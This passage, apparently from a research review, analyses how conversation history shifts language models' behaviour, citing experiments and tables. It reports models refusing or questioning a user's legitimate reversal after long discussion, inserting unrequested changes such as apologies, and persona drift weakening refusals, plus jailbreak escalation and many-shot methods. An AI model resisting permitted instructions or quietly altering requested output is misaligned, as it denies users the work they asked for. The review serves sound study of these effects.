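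With no history, all 130 requests produced the message. That test covered five of the six models, because Gemini was no longer available. After the ten rounds, the number of messages out of 45 attempts varied widely:

| Model | Messages written |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 |

Of the 197 messages in these counts, 71 contained changes that the user hadn't asked for, such as an added apology. The ranking may also depend on the scenario. In another test, the user decided partway through a conversation to keep a company private, and only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision faithfully. None of the nine came from GPT-5.4, which represented the GPT models in that test.

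The history clearly made some models less compliant, which is the opposite of a jailbreak. The results also don't show that the shift was hard to reverse. A model that simply weighed the evidence might side with ten rounds of discussion over one instruction. The executive gave no reason for the reversal, and in 38 of its 41 failures Claude asked for an explanation or reconsideration instead of refusing outright. If a short explanation would have been enough to make the models comply, the shift was not hard to reverse, but Yang notes that this is untested.

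Some models also seem to have responded to the decision itself. Kimi wrote 14 of 15 messages closing the role but only 12 of 30 offering reinstatement. GLM-5 wrote all 15 messages closing the role and 19 of 30 offering reinstatement. Claude resisted writing both kinds of message, which is more consistent with an effect of history.

Yang emphasizes that the models had helped to build the history they later defended. But no model was tested on the same discussion with replies written by someone else, so the results can't show that a model's own participation mattered. The models also wrote different replies during the ten rounds, so their histories differed by the final request. Withholding an office email is at least a form of non-compliance, so this experiment is more relevant to refusals than the studies of tone are. But a model may question a sudden change of plan for quite different reasons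 than it would refuse a dangerous request.

### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Removing a model's replies from a conversation while keeping the user's messages can test whether those replies carry an effect forward. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 627 ordinary tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries, tool use, summarizing and describing data. The user revealed each task in pieces over several turns. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B.

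The researchers replayed 2,973 completed conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged", then had the model write a new final answer. The average score rose by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Revealing the task gradually had lowered scores by 0.137 to 0.224, depending on the model, so removing the replies recovered only a small part of the loss on average.

Shorter context doesn't seem to explain the gain. On a controlled subset of 264 conversations, the short replacement raised scores by 0.069, and repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of each original reply raised them by 0.068. The content of the replies therefore mattered, at least on these tasks, and their length had little or no separate effect.

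The average effect was small, but some effects were large, in both directions. Removing the replies raised tool-use scores by 0.223 but lowered programming scores by 0.133, presumably because earlier answers contained useful work. It also lowered DeepSeek's average score by 0.149. Among tasks graded only as right or wrong, removing the replies corrected 51% of the failures and turned 15% of the successes into failures.

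In a further test, the researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. However, some of these improvements could have been due to chance, because each conversation had about six replies to try and outcomes varied between runs. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. A reply's distance from the final request was almost unrelated to its effect, so early replies did not simply lose influence as the conversation went on.

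Removing the model's old replies changed the result, which shows that they can keep affecting the model but not that their influence is hard to reverse. The study also doesn't show whether it matters that the model wrote the replies itself, because replacing them with "Acknowledged" removes their information as well as their wording, and the study didn't try another model's replies with the same content. None of the tasks tested safety, so although a wrong assumption can spoil a later calculation, we don't know from this study whether earlier compliance would weaken a later refusal.

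### From changes of manner to refusals

*The Assistant Axis* links drift to harmful answers more directly. It assigned models one of 275 roles, then asked an unrelated question followed by a harmful one. The further a model's internal activity moved from its usual assistant character during the first reply, the more often it gave a harmful answer on the next turn. The correlations were moderate, from 0.39 to 0.52.

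The kind of character mattered as well as its distance from the model's usual one. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved the model about equally far, but it gave harmful answers more often as the demon. A change of manner can therefore accompany weaker refusals without always causing them. The role instruction was also still in the context when the harmful question arrived, so the experiment doesn't show that the shift persists without it.

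To test for a ratchet in jailbreaks, researchers could use an escalation and a many-shot prompt that make the same harmful answer equally likely. They would then add identical refusals after each and count how many it took to return the answer's likelihood to its level before the attack. If more refusals were needed after the escalation, its effect would be harder to undo than that of the fabricated examples. None of the conversation studies here made that comparison.
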